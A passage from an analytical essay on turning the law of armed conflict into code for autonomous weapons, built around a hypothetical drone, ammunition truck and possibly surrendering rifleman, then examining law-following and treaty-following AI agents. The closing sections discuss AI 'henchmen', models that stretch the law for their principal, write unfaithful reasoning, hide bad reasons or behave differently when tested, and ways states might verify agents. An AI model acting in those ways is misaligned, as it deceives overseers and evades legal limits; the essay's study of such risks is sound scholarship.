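A separate module handles distinction before the five tests begin, removing any decision aimed at civilians or at people who are hors de combat. Zurek and colleagues assume that this module works, and the case of the man with the rifle depends on that assumption. They expect that software will soon tell military aircraft from civilian ones, but they accept that it is much harder to recognise a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities.

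The proportionality test in the list is the 2022 version. The formula printed in 2023 requires military advantage to be no greater than *p* times a civilian welfare score, which falls as harm rises. For a given level of harm, the formula makes a more valuable target harder to attack lawfully, which reverses the proportionality rule. The error is probably unintentional, but a weapon programmed with this formula would refuse some attacks because their military advantage was too high.

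Neither version specifies a value for *p* or who should choose it. Zurek and colleagues think the main difficulty is scoring harm and advantage. They suggest writing a formula for the scores or training a model on examples that people have scored. If those people were officers of the deploying state, the program would learn how that state values civilians against military gains, and every later test would use that valuation.

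Under the framework, the commander sets the goals and decides which tests to delegate to the program. The commander might delegate only the search for the least harmful option, or can score harm and advantage personally and let the program do the rest. In every case the commander remains legally responsible and must know how reliable the system is, roughly how it will behave, and how the enemy might interfere with it. The system is hypothetical, and Kwik and colleagues say they make no claims about how engineers would build the modules, or whether they could.

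### What programmers and lawyers must settle first

People have to agree on what a formula should contain before anyone can write it. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has described this earlier stage. She doubts that programmers can translate abstract legal concepts directly into code, although she notes that tax software reliably does something similar. *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (Deeks, 2020) proposes the more modest aim of building programs that make predictions relevant to a legal question, which a lawyer then answers.

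She argues that coders and lawyers first have to identify which rules of law govern the operation and which facts matter most under those rules. Her summary of the argument, the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), gives the example of a program that predicts whether a person is enough of a security threat to detain. It might consider hostile acts, age, earlier detentions, employment, tribal relationships and contacts. Choosing these factors involves legal judgment, because including tribal relationships treats a person's tribe as relevant to whether an army may detain them.

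The programmers then train the system on past cases and may set it to show only high-confidence predictions. Finally, a military lawyer decides whether the person meets the legal test and advises the commander. Deeks expects useful side effects. The process could force officials to agree about the law before an operation, let departments other than the Defense Department take part, and make past decisions easier to audit.

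But if the past cases in the training data record whom an army detained or attacked, without an independent judgement of whether it was right to do so, the program will learn the army's habits and mistakes, and its version of the law will be an apology for what the army already does.

In the truck case too, a lawyer has to define "surrendering" before a programmer can use the word. The lawyer has to say whether a man who raises one hand but keeps hold of his rifle has expressed his intention clearly enough for Article 41, and whether he must also stop walking to count as surrendering.

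### Running the truck case

Suppose the lawyers have answered these questions, and the drone has three rules:

1. It may attack only an enemy ammunition truck inside the mission area.
2. It must not attack if the expected number of civilian deaths is above five.
3. It must not attack if a surrendering person is within the blast radius.

The third rule is stricter than Article 41, which forbids making such a person the object of an attack but does not mention bystanders when the target is something else. A cautious programmer might choose this kind of simplification.

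The drone has identified the truck, so the first rule allows the attack. The three expected deaths in the house are within the limit, so the second rule does not block it. The drone will strike unless "surrendering" is true for the man with the rifle, who is standing within the blast radius.

If the value is unknown, the third condition is undetermined, and so is the conclusion, even though the first two conditions are satisfied. The drone still has to do something, so somebody must decide in advance how it treats missing information.

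| Is the man surrendering? | Unknown counts as "no" | Unknown counts as "yes" | Unknown goes to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Hold fire | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| False | Strike | Strike | Strike |
| Unknown | Strike | Hold fire | Wait for an answer |

Three drones with identical rules can therefore act differently at the same truck. The Protocol does not settle the programmer's choice, since its presumption in cases of doubt concerns civilian status, and the test under Article 41 is what the attacker should have recognised. If the drone is set to refer the question to a person, it still needs a default for when the radio link fails.

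Even if the software estimates the probability of surrender, someone still has to choose a threshold. With an estimate of 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 gives "no" and a threshold of 0.2 gives "yes".

The phrasing of a rule can also hide the default. Arkin's governor worked from a list of statements about the situation, and a statement missing from the list would presumably have counted as false. Doubt about whether a target was an enemy prevented a shot, because identification was a condition for firing, but doubt about whether he had surrendered would not have prevented one, because surrender was a condition for holding fire.

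The two charges against international law also apply to this choice. If unknown counts as "no", a drone with poor cameras will strike more often than one with good cameras, so a state that wants more strikes has a reason not to improve its cameras. If unknown counts as "yes", anyone standing near a truck in an ambiguous posture can protect it, and an armed force may decide the drone is useless.

### What formal rules can guarantee

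Despite these problems, formal rules have advantages over a commander's instinct or a trained model. Outsiders can inspect them, so a reader can find the fault in Arkin's override or in the printed proportionality formula by working through it on paper. Formal rules also produce the same answer from the same inputs on every drone that runs the program, however long the battle has lasted.

They also let engineers prove statements about when the weapon will strike. Each of the three conditions in the truck case can be true, false or unknown, which gives 27 combinations, few enough to check one by one. If the drone requires the first condition to be true and treats unknown as false for the other two, it strikes in four of the 27. If unknown always counts against attacking, it strikes in only one. In both cases, it never strikes when "surrendering" is true. For larger programs, engineers can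 use software to prove such statements.

The proof, however, covers only a variable in the program, not whether that variable matches what the man is doing. If the camera software mistakes his raised rifle for an aimed one, it sets "surrendering" to false and the drone strikes, yet the proof remains valid. If the software makes this mistake with one surrendering man in ten, a drone with provably correct rules will attack about one in ten of the surrendering men it encounters when the other rules allow a strike.

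Kwik and colleagues accept that the two parts of their framework need different evidence. They would verify the legal tests by formal and legal analysis, and the learned modules by measuring their accuracy on the device's intended task. That accuracy holds only for conditions like those of the test. If engineers have tested the camera software on soldiers who drop their weapons and raise both hands, the results are weak evidence of how it will classify a man who walks out from behind a truck holding his rifle by the barrel.

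## Rules that turn on judgement: doubt, proportionality and precautions

Even careful testing of the camera software is not enough for a commander to predict how many of the people a drone attacks will be civilians, because that also depends on how many of the people in view are fighters.

### Distinction where most people are civilians

Suppose a drone watches 1,000 people in a town, and 20 of them are fighters. Its software flags 95 per cent of the fighters (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 95 per cent of the civilians (its specificity). It will flag 19 of the 20 fighters, but also 5 per cent of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. The maker could truthfully call this software 95 per cent accurate, even though 72 per cent of the people it flags are civilians.

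The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the share of fighters in the crowd, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity, the probability that a flagged person is a fighter is

*P* = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*))

In the town, *P* is 0.28. If engineers raise the specificity to 99.9 per cent, the software flags about one civilian along with the 19 fighters, and *P* rises to 0.95. Moving the drone can raise *P* even more. On a front line where 980 of the 1,000 people are fighters, the original software would flag 931 fighters and one civilian. A single accuracy figure is therefore not enough to establish whether a weapon can meet the requirement of distinction.

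A second look helps if its errors are independent of those in the first. Requiring two positive readings would then reduce the number of civilians flagged in the town from 49 to two or three, though the system would miss about one more fighter. But a camera that mistakes a broom for a rifle will probably make the same mistake a second later, so a different kind of sensor would help more than another picture.

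### How much doubt the law tolerates

A person whom the original software flags in the town is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter, and no plausible reading of Article 50(1) would let the drone fire on the flag alone. The improved software is a harder case. One in twenty of the people it flags is still a civilian, but if the slightest doubt triggered the presumption of civilian status, soldiers could hardly ever fire.

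States disagree on how much doubt triggers the presumption. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect their troops. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* used to deny that customary law contained such a presumption. Since July 2023 it has told commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets, but like the Protocol and the UK declaration, it does not express the threshold as a percentage.

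A programmer who picks a threshold of certainty for firing is making a judgement about values. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a fighter, *C* the harm of killing a civilian by mistake, and *F* the harm of letting a fighter go. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*C* from firing and *pF* from holding fire. A program that minimises expected harm will fire when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *C*/*F*. A threshold of 95 per cent therefore treats killing a civilian by mistake as 19 times as bad as letting a fighter go, while a threshold of 80 per cent treats it as four times as bad. A better camera makes *p* more reliable, but the programmer must still choose the ratio *C*/*F*.

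Legal experts from governments, international organisations and universities discussed this rule at a workshop in Stockholm in November 2022. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) report in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* that most or all of them agreed that engineers might be able to encode doubt, but that the code should serve as a fail-safe and not replace a person's evaluation. A coded threshold could then stop an attack that a person had approved, much as Arkin's governor can, but it could never replace that approval.

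### When the facts are clear and the law is not

Doubt can also arise when the facts are plain but hard to classify. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same theft whatever his motive. He remains protected if he steals for personal gain, but if he does it to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers may attack him while he does so.

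Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*), lists other activities that can count as direct participation but are hard to detect, such as keeping lookout or calling in mortar fire by mobile phone. He suggests that a cautious program would treat all these people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence of participation. It could still identify someone pointing a weapon at soldiers. He argues that soldiers facing an enemy without uniforms often have to do much the same, holding their fire until somebody commits a hostile act.

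Engineers could probably code this cautious rule. It would spare some people an army may lawfully attack, including most lookouts, so it passes the utopia test only if armed forces are willing to give up those targets.

Surrender raises a similar problem because, according to the ICRC, there is no single agreed way to express it. Belgium and France, among others, regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate. Drones coded to these two readings could classify the same flag differently, even if both detected it correctly. The ICRC also thinks a machine might confuse a soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands with one about to shoulder his and fire.

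Wood replies that Article 41 protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the person surrendering has to make that intention clear, for instance by laying down arms and raising both hands, and the attacker does not have to guess it. Wood says machines can reliably recognise such patterns. This reply is convincing for the standard gestures, but less convincing for the man by the ammunition truck, who has a rifle in one hand and may or may not be surrendering.

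For Wood, an attacker's duties to wounded soldiers depend on what the attacker could have known. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at the people in front of him, but the pilot of a fast jet can't, so the law does not expect the same from both. An American military tribunal adopted this approach in the *Hostages* case after the Second World War, judging commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. Lawyers call this the Rendulic Rule, after one of the defendants.

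Under this rule, the less a drone can see, the less its user has to recognise, but the duty to take precautions limits the advantage an army might gain by buying poor cameras. The ICRC reads this duty to mean that an army cannot use an autonomous weapon as an excuse for omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. Wood reaches a similar result for a different reason. He thinks the limits of a system restrict the missions on which a commander may use it.

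### Whether a weapon can break the rule

Wood mainly argues that distinction binds the people who attack, not their equipment. A rifle or a bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and the law has never required it to. The commander must know the weapon's weaknesses and avoid using it where they would make the attack unlawful. A commander who accepts this has to do something like the base-rate calculation before sending the drone into the town.

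Wood tests the argument on an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and an office building next door. He assumes proportionality would permit up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the command centre, or send in a small armed drone. The drone recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. It would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the drone is lawful if the bomb is, and that the attacker must choose the drone because it is expected to kill fewer civilians.

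One objection is that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, whereas the drone selects a cleaner and shoots him. Wood answers that in both cases the commander directs the attack at the command centre and knows that some civilians will probably die. He argues that the drone isn't an agent and makes no decisions, so nobody targets the cleaner separately.

The disagreement is about what counts as one attack. Wood treats the whole operation against the building as a single attack. The ICRC holds that an attack occurs each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a person or object, and that each attack began when a human activated the weapon. On that view, the operation contains many attacks, including one against the cleaner, and the user had to make sure beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful. The ICRC acknowledges that views on this differ. Bruun and colleagues found a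 related dispute over whether a "specific military objective" can be a class of targets or must be one particular target.

Wood is persuasive about the outcome, since it would be strange for a law that protects civilians to require the weapon that kills more of them. But his conclusion that the drone is lawful depends on the limit of twenty deaths, which he assumes "for concreteness".

### Proportionality as a formula

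The proportionality rule can be written as

*H* ≤ *k* × *A*

where *H* is the expected civilian harm, *A* is the anticipated military advantage, and *k* is an exchange rate that states how much harm one unit of advantage can justify. It is the same kind of test as the ratio in the Dutch researchers' framework, with *k* in place of their limit *p*.

In the truck case, *H* is the three expected deaths in the house. Suppose a planner scores the truck's destruction at *A* = 5. If *k* is 0.5, the attack may cause at most 2.5 expected deaths, so the formula forbids it. If *k* is 1, the limit is 5 and the formula permits it. The Protocol does not give a value for *k* or a scale for *A*.

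The two gaps are connected because a value of *k* means nothing until somebody has fixed the scale for scoring advantage. If the planner multiplies every advantage score by ten and divides *k* by ten, the results stay the same. Fixing *k* alone does not restrain a state, because with *k* locked at 0.5, a planner who wants the strike only has to score the truck at 6. To pass the apology test, the program would need protection against both changes to *k* and generous scoring.

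Calculating *H* also requires choices. Article 51(5)(b) covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, so a programmer who combines them into one number has to decide how many broken legs, or how much damage to a hospital roof, equals one death. Foreseeable indirect harm also counts, and the ICRC sets no limit of time or distance on it.

Very different risks can also have the same average. If the ten residents face independent risks, the chance that all of them die is about six in a million. If the only danger is that the whole house collapses, all ten die with probability 0.3. *H* is 3 in both cases, so the formula gives the same result, though a commander might judge them differently. The Protocol does not specify whether a risk of one very bad outcome should weigh more than the average suggests.

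The formula also assumes that twice the advantage justifies twice the harm, so a target of high enough value could justify any number of deaths. Anyone who thinks there must be an upper limit would have to add one, and the Protocol gives no number for that either.

### One truck or the whole convoy

Planners also have to decide whether to assess military advantage for each part of an attack or for the attack as a whole. Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and six other states have declared that they consider the attack as a whole, and the US *Law of War Manual* takes the same approach.

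This can change the result. Suppose the truck is one of ten, and destroying all ten would stop an enemy offensive. A planner who looks at this truck alone scores it at 5, and with *k* at 0.5 the program holds fire. If the planner instead scores the whole operation at 100 and credits each truck with a tenth of that, this truck scores 10, and the program accepts up to five expected deaths in the strike on it.

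The ICRC accepts that several strikes can form a single attack, but says that the attack must be a finite event with defined limits. Its example is a set of loitering weapons sent against individual radars as part of an attack on the enemy's air-defence system. If the strikes have no such connection, the user must assess each one separately. A programmer would have to represent this connection as data, which a planner would probably enter by hand.

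### What courts and commanders provide

Because the law sets no numerical threshold, courts have used the judgement of a reasonable person as the standard. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. A committee that advised the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign proposed relying on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would weigh military advantage and civilian injury in the same way. It also expected commanders from different military traditions to disagree in close cases.

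The corporal told Kennedy that twenty-five women and children would be too many. That rules out very high values of *k*, but an answer like his does not determine whether *k* should be 0.5 or 1.

The legal scholar Adil Haque, whom Kalpouzos cites, describes disputes about proportionality as "substantive, not semantic". Governments could define "excessive", but people who disagree about how many lives a truck is worth would still disagree after accepting the definition. Setting a value for *k* would only turn their dispute into one about that number.

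In 2019, two lawyers, Schmitt and Schauss, wrote the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as formulas. Kalpouzos notes that they warned against reducing targeting to mechanical calculation and meant their formulas to inform the people who decide. At the Stockholm workshop and in other talks, a few states and experts have said that the law does not in itself prevent a program from computing elements of military advantage or incidental harm. According to Bruun and colleagues, several participants replied that users would then have to be willing to put numbers on the values they give to different factors.

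Putting numbers on those values is useful because it exposes inconsistency. A commander who approves the truck strike with *A* at 5 has accepted a *k* of at least 0.6. If the same commander refuses another strike with the same advantage and two expected deaths, the refusal implies a *k* below 0.4. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as children in the second house, but the commander now has to state it. A legal adviser could use the formula this way without using it to make any decisions.

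### Why "feasible" changes during an attack

The duty to take feasible precautions presents a different difficulty, because what is practicable can change from one minute to the next.

Suppose the drone arrives with fuel for twenty minutes, and the residents have begun to leave the house. Waiting ten minutes seems feasible. Then the truck's driver starts the engine, or an enemy radar detects the drone, and waiting may no longer be feasible. If a second drone with a better camera arrives, it becomes feasible to check whether the man with the rifle is surrendering. A fixed list of precautions, written by programmers before the mission, would have required too much of the drone at one moment and too little at another.

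The program could recalculate as events unfold. Suppose waiting would cut the expected deaths from a strike to one, but with a 0.4 chance that the truck drives away first. Expected advantage would fall from 5 to 3, and expected deaths from 3 to 0.6. Waiting would therefore save 2.4 expected lives and lose 2 points of expected advantage. Better sensors and forecasts can improve these estimates, but they cannot show whether an army must accept that loss to save those lives. Applying the word "feasible" therefore requires its own exchange rate between lives and military advantage.

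What is feasible also depends on the army's other weapons. If one of them would let a person watch the house and cancel the strike, the ICRC says the rules on precautions may require the army to use that weapon instead. The drone's program cannot take this into account unless someone enters data on what else is available. The ICRC also says that a technical feature such as automatic deactivation does not fulfil the duty by itself, although a commander choosing between autonomous weapons may have to pick one that allows rapid intervention.

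The law also imposes a duty to cancel an attack once it "becomes apparent" that it would be unlawful. If nobody is watching, it is hard to say to whom this could become apparent. The ICRC bases its demand for supervision and timely deactivation partly on this duty, and adds that instructions issued before an attack are not enough. Some states disagree, and have argued at Bruun and colleagues' workshop and elsewhere that the law does not necessarily require a person to stay in control from activation until the weapon strikes. The United States and the United Kingdom hold that people can exercise their judgement well in advance if technology and circumstances allow.

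### The claim that law cannot become an algorithm

Kalpouzos objects to the very expectation that engineers and governments will work through these difficulties. He criticises lawyers who treat autonomous weapons as a question of compatibility, taking the rules as given and asking only whether a machine can apply them. He also warns campaigners against relying on the argument that these weapons violate the law, because engineers may solve the technical problems one at a time. He thinks the value of law lies in the part that cannot be computed.

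Kalpouzos draws on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued from the 1960s onwards that human understanding depends on know-how, feelings and a body, and that nobody could write all this down as symbols for a computer. He extends the argument to machine learning. A neural network does not need a programmer to write the rules, but he says it still follows preset parameters and mimics thought. In his view, it would need something like a human body, with its needs, pains and cultural background, for things to matter to it as they matter to people. He therefore wants soldiers and lawyers to take responsibility for judgements about killing rather than hand them to a system that only appears to have resolved the hard questions.

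Gregor Noll, a scholar of international law, goes further and argues that AI cannot be brought under law at all. Kendall (2019) sets out his reasoning in *Law's Ends*. A written law is an external command that becomes law in practice when people take it in through study and choose to comply. Code sends commands outward to act on the world, and these commands do not pass through anyone's consciousness. A person who applies a law must also judge whether it fits the case, and no further rule can make that judgement for them. Noll adds that an autonomous weapon subject to a law made by others would no longer be autonomous.

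This last point depends on an ambiguity in the word "autonomous". In philosophy, an autonomous being makes its own law, but people debating weapons use the word even for a landmine. A weapon can be autonomous in this second sense while following rules that somebody else wrote.

The argument that no rule can govern its own application is stronger, but it applies to people too. A lieutenant cannot consult an endless series of rules about how to apply the proportionality rule, and at some point relies on training and the army's habits instead, as Meier's account of interpretive communities would suggest. Whether training can also enable a machine to apply the rule without further rules is partly an empirical question. Kalpouzos wrote in 2020 that AI had so far failed at anything beyond mechanical tasks and could never succeed. This looks weaker now, since models trained on text answer open-ended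 legal questions that nobody reduced to rules for them.

Their success does not refute the moral part of Kalpouzos's case. Even if a machine gave the answers that a good commander would give, it would still matter to him that nobody had exercised judgement. Wood would reply that the commander did so by deciding to deploy the weapon knowing what it was likely to do. This reply is more convincing the more the commander could foresee. It works well for a ten-minute mission against radars in a desert, but much less well for a week-long mission in a city, where the commander can't have considered most of the cases that the machine will encounter.

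Kendall also questions the scope of Noll's account, noting that it describes law in a Western, monotheistic tradition and does not seem to cover other legal orders. She worries that bringing machines under the law of war might reproduce its inequality, since that law grew up alongside European colonialism and protected some populations more than others.

### Human judgement as a legal requirement

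The ICRC insists that people decide whether an attack is lawful, but it does not go as far as Noll because it leaves technical tasks to machines. It bases the requirement for human decisions partly on the Protocol, which addresses some precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and partly on its objection to reducing legal assessments to numbers.

Better technology would weaken only some of these arguments. The ICRC says that only humans can reliably assess the context of a possible surrender, and a good enough machine would disprove this. It would not affect the claim that the law assigns the decision to people. According to Bruun and colleagues, states are divided over whether the present limits are technical or legal, and the workshop did not resolve this. There was broad agreement at the workshop that the law allows some, but not unlimited, reliance on autonomous functions.

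The best reply to the demand for human judgement is that human commanders face the same vagueness. They have no value for *k* either, and they often decide with poor information while under fire. The law accepts their judgement if it was reasonable, so it would be odd to reject a machine for lacking a value for *k*.

A hundred commanders will judge a hundred strikes somewhat differently, so one commander's bad judgement affects only some of them, whereas a hundred drones with the same *k* will repeat the same mistake whenever similar facts arise. A mistake is also easier to find and correct in one program than in a hundred people, provided somebody looks for it. The comparison with human commanders refutes the argument that vagueness alone disqualifies machines, but it gives no reason to examine a program's values less closely than a single officer's.

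### What perfect sensors would leave open

One way to separate the technical problems from the value choices is to imagine that the drone has perfect information about what everyone near the truck is doing and intends, and about every consequence of a strike.

| Question at the truck | What perfect information would settle | What people would still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person a lawful target? | What the person is doing, and why | Which acts count as direct participation |
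| Is the man surrendering? | His posture, his grip on the rifle and his intention | Which gestures express surrender clearly enough |
| How sure must the drone be? | The whole question, because no doubt remains | Nothing |
| Is the civilian harm excessive? | Exactly who would die and what the strike would damage | *k*, the scale for *A*, and what counts as one attack |
| Should the drone wait? | When the residents will leave and when the truck will go | How much military advantage to give up for their safety |

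Real sensors will never be perfect, so armed forces will still need a threshold for doubt. But the choice of threshold matters less as sensors improve, because fewer people fall between a threshold of 80 per cent and one of 95. Better sensors do not make the choice of *k* less important. Two states could fit the same perfect sensors to their drones, agree that the truck is worth 5 and that exactly three residents will die, and still reach opposite decisions because one has set *k* at 0.5 and the other at 1.

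## AI agents that read and follow a treaty

A programmer who hard-codes proportionality has to replace the word "excessive" with something a program can calculate, such as a limit based on *k*. An agent built on a large language model can work with the word itself. It can read Article 51(5)(b) of the Protocol, apply it to the information it has about the truck and the house, and write a conclusion without a value for *k*.

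### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), base a general proposal on this ability. They want AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, to serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which are also loyal but obey the law only when breaking it would probably get their principals into trouble.

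O'Keefe and colleagues argue that much of the earlier legal scholarship relies on an outdated assumption, that engineers would hard-code a small, fixed set of rules before deployment. Scholars expected this because they thought computers could not interpret open-textured law, whose general wording leaves many cases to judgement. They cite Deeks, who wrote in 2020 that the programmers of lethal autonomous systems would have to encode every applicable rule of the law of war. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that today's models can reason about legal texts with some reliability and look up the law with search tools. They expect future agents to notice when the law changes and to consult lawyers in hard cases. They therefore argue that engineers should give an agent a general disposition to obey the law instead of a list of commands.

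A language model can use the word "surrendering" without anyone defining it first. But an agent that accepts three deaths to destroy one truck has still weighed lives against military advantage. It learned how to make that trade-off during training, and an inspector would find the learned valuation much harder to locate than a number in a program.

O'Keefe and colleagues put core criminal, constitutional and tort law first rather than asking for perfect obedience to every law. They would perhaps let an agent take an action that may be illegal if the risk is small enough. They consider future agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer, and they exclude robots. An armed force could still put such an agent in charge of a drone, since people fly drones from computers.

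### From national law to treaties

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) apply the idea to relations between states. Their agent refuses to do what a designated treaty forbids. They call this treaty an "AI-guiding treaty". The term mainly refers to the text that engineers align the agent to, but it also covers the institutions around that text, such as a tribunal. They focus on agents that states deploy for military, intelligence, logistical or economic work, and mostly leave out private companies' agents.

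O'Keefe and colleagues argue that democratically enacted law is a more legitimate guide for machines than a company's moral code. No world parliament enacts treaties, so Maas and Olasunkanmi appeal instead to the consent of states, which is an ascending argument in Koskenniemi's terms. They think this consent makes treaties an acceptable minimum standard.

The two proposals also differ on the machine's legal position. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights. Under treaty-following AI, the treaty binds only states, and the agent uses the text as a technical limit on the goals it may accept and the steps it may take. Some AI companies already train models on a written "constitution" in a similar way. The agent is supposed to assess whether an action is lawful, whereas a henchman would assess only the consequences of a breach for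 its state.

### The commitment problem

Suppose two rival states agree not to use AI agents to attack each other's power grids. To verify compliance, each state would have to see how the other instructs its agents, which would expose military secrets. The same problem has undermined past arms control agreements.

An agent might also attack the grid without orders. A third party could hijack it, it could ignore its instructions, or it could act as a henchman and decide that the attack would help its state. The victim could not easily tell whether the attack was ordered and might assume that it was. A government that intends to keep the agreement therefore has no way to prove that intention to its rival.

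States have always had some trouble controlling their soldiers and officials, but Maas and Olasunkanmi expect AI agents to make the problem worse. People sometimes refuse unlawful orders on moral grounds or leak them to the press. They also fear prosecution, foreign sanctions and damage to their careers. A loyal but lawless AI agent would have much less reason to refuse an unlawful order. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which people behaved more dishonestly when they delegated a task to a machine, and machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

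If both states deploy agents that refuse to attack the grid, neither needs to read the other's orders. Maas and Olasunkanmi also hope that such agents could make long-term promises credible. A state that leads in AI might promise to share the benefits with a weaker one, which otherwise probably could not enforce the promise later.

### How the agent would check an instruction

Maas and Olasunkanmi describe one simple way to build such an agent, without claiming that it is the best. It uses a reasoning model, a language model that writes out intermediate steps (its chain of thought) before it answers. Before it accepts a goal or takes an action, the agent goes through these steps:

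1. It looks for possible breaches of the treaty in the goal and in its own plan for reaching it.
2. It identifies the provision that the plan might breach and works through the plausible readings.
3. If the text is not clear enough, it consults other rules of international law or a tribunal's rulings, as far as the treaty allows, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares this with an acceptable level of legal risk.
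5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and looks for another way to reach the goal. Otherwise it can go ahead.

Suppose a commander tells the agent in charge of the drone to destroy the ammunition truck. The goal is lawful because the truck is a military objective, but the plan raises questions about the ten residents and the man with the rifle. After working through the readings, the agent estimates a 0.3 probability that the strike would be a breach. The agent refuses if the acceptable risk is set at 0.2 and strikes if it is set at 0.4.

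This design does not need *k*, but someone must set another number, the acceptable risk. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the treaty or a tribunal could define it. If the deploying state could set it alone, that state could make the agent as obedient as it liked.

A full legal analysis of every action would take a lot of time and computing power. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could rely on legal intuition in routine cases, as law-abiding people do, or reuse stored reasoning from similar cases. Stored reasoning would help a drone that has fuel for only twenty minutes, but a mistake in that reasoning would spread to every drone that used it.

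The written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that a model trained to please its users may stretch the law in its principal's favour, or assume unlikely facts that would make an action lawful. At the truck, it might assume that the residents have already left. If engineers penalise a model for writing down bad reasons, it may learn to leave them out but still act on them.

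States could insist on agents whose reasoning they can verify, or they could test agents on many cases until every party accepts the answers, however the agents reach them. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that nobody can read a judge's mind either, but they also give the reply that judges probably share the concepts of the people who drafted the law, while a machine may not. Tests are also less reliable because some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

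### How states could check each other's agents

Treaty-following agents would spare states from monitoring each other's orders, but each state would still need to know that its rival's agents follow the treaty. According to Maas and Olasunkanmi, inspectors could check that a model running in a data centre has the same numerical parameters as a version approved by all parties. They could also check its training data for tampering and monitor the centre's energy use for signs of computation that does not appear in the model's written reasoning. Some companies already let foreign governments examine their source code in secure facilities, which is a precedent for such inspections.

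Another option is to require every agent to connect regularly to a certified server. The server could compare a random sample of the agent's legal judgements with those of an independent agent, or apply the treaty's limits while the agent is reasoning.

A state might still run unrestricted agents in a hidden data centre or through a nominally private company. Maas and Olasunkanmi think large data centres are hard to hide, but they leave open how a treaty could ensure that each new version of a model still follows the treaty.

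Verification is harder for weapons. An enemy can jam a drone's link to its server, so the drone must be able to work without it. But if the drone carries its own copy of the model, its owner can replace that copy after inspectors leave, and checks on data centres will not reveal the change.

### Reading the treaty under the Vienna Convention

An agent needs a method for ranking different readings of a treaty, and Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provide one. These rules of interpretation apply to all states, including the United States, which has not ratified the Convention but whose State Department accepts that it codifies customary law. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that the Convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty. They argue that even if a machine cannot interpret anything "in good faith", as Article 31 requires, this would make one rule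 harder to apply but would not disqualify the machine, whose reading guides its own conduct and has no authority over others.

Suppose the designated treaty contains the Protocol's rules on attacks, and the agent must decide whether three expected deaths would be "excessive" for an attack on this truck.

Article 31(1) starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. "Excessive" ordinarily means more than something justifies, and here that something is a "concrete and direct" military advantage. A vague hope of demoralising the enemy would not count. If the treaty's purpose is to protect the victims of war, this favours the residents in a doubtful case. Maas and Olasunkanmi advise drafters to state the purpose clearly, because an agent given only a list of constraints may find ways round them.

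They also apply the principle of effectiveness, preferring a reading that allows the treaty to have its proper effect. This excludes two extreme readings: that any number of deaths is acceptable, since the rule would then forbid nothing, and that no deaths are acceptable, which would make the word "excessive" pointless. Three deaths for one truck falls between these extremes.

Under Article 31(2), the context includes the rest of the treaty, its preamble and annexes, and related agreements made when the parties concluded it. The agent would find the duty to take feasible precautions in that context, so it should first check whether it could wait for the residents to leave, and then assess whether three deaths are too many.

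Under Article 31(3), the agent must also take account of any subsequent agreement between the parties about interpretation, and of subsequent practice that establishes their agreement. The ten states' declarations about assessing an attack as a whole would be relevant, but they do not by themselves show agreement among more than 170 parties.

The same paragraph brings in any relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties, such as human rights treaties. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that, to keep the search manageable, the agent could consult one other body of law at a time, perhaps chosen at random, and stop when it finds guidance. If the choice is random, two identical drones could consult different bodies of law and reach different conclusions about the same truck.

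If the meaning is still ambiguous or obscure, or the result is manifestly absurd or unreasonable, Article 32 lets the agent turn to supplementary means, such as negotiation records. These are often scattered, and some are closed to the public.

The agent has now excluded the extreme readings, but it may still be unable to decide whether three deaths are excessive. Article 31 requires it to consider both the treaty's purpose and the practice of the parties, but does not specify how much weight to give each. These are the sources of Koskenniemi's descending and ascending arguments, so the Convention does not resolve the conflict he found between them.

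Even if the man with the rifle is surrendering, a literal reading of the rules would not count his death in the blast, because Article 41 does not mention bystanders and the proportionality rule covers only harm to civilians and civilian objects. A reading based on purpose might still protect him, since it would be strange to forbid shooting him but ignore his death in an explosion.

Maas and Olasunkanmi admit that governments may not want a neutral interpreter. A state's lawyers often look for a defensible reading that favours their client, and the state will probably want its agents to do the same. Maas and Olasunkanmi think treaty partners might accept small differences as "the price of doing business". But in the truck case, a small difference in interpretation decides whether the drone fires on a truck beside ten people. An agent that always chose its owner's preferred reading would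 refuse only attacks that no lawyer could defend, and would come close to failing the apology test.

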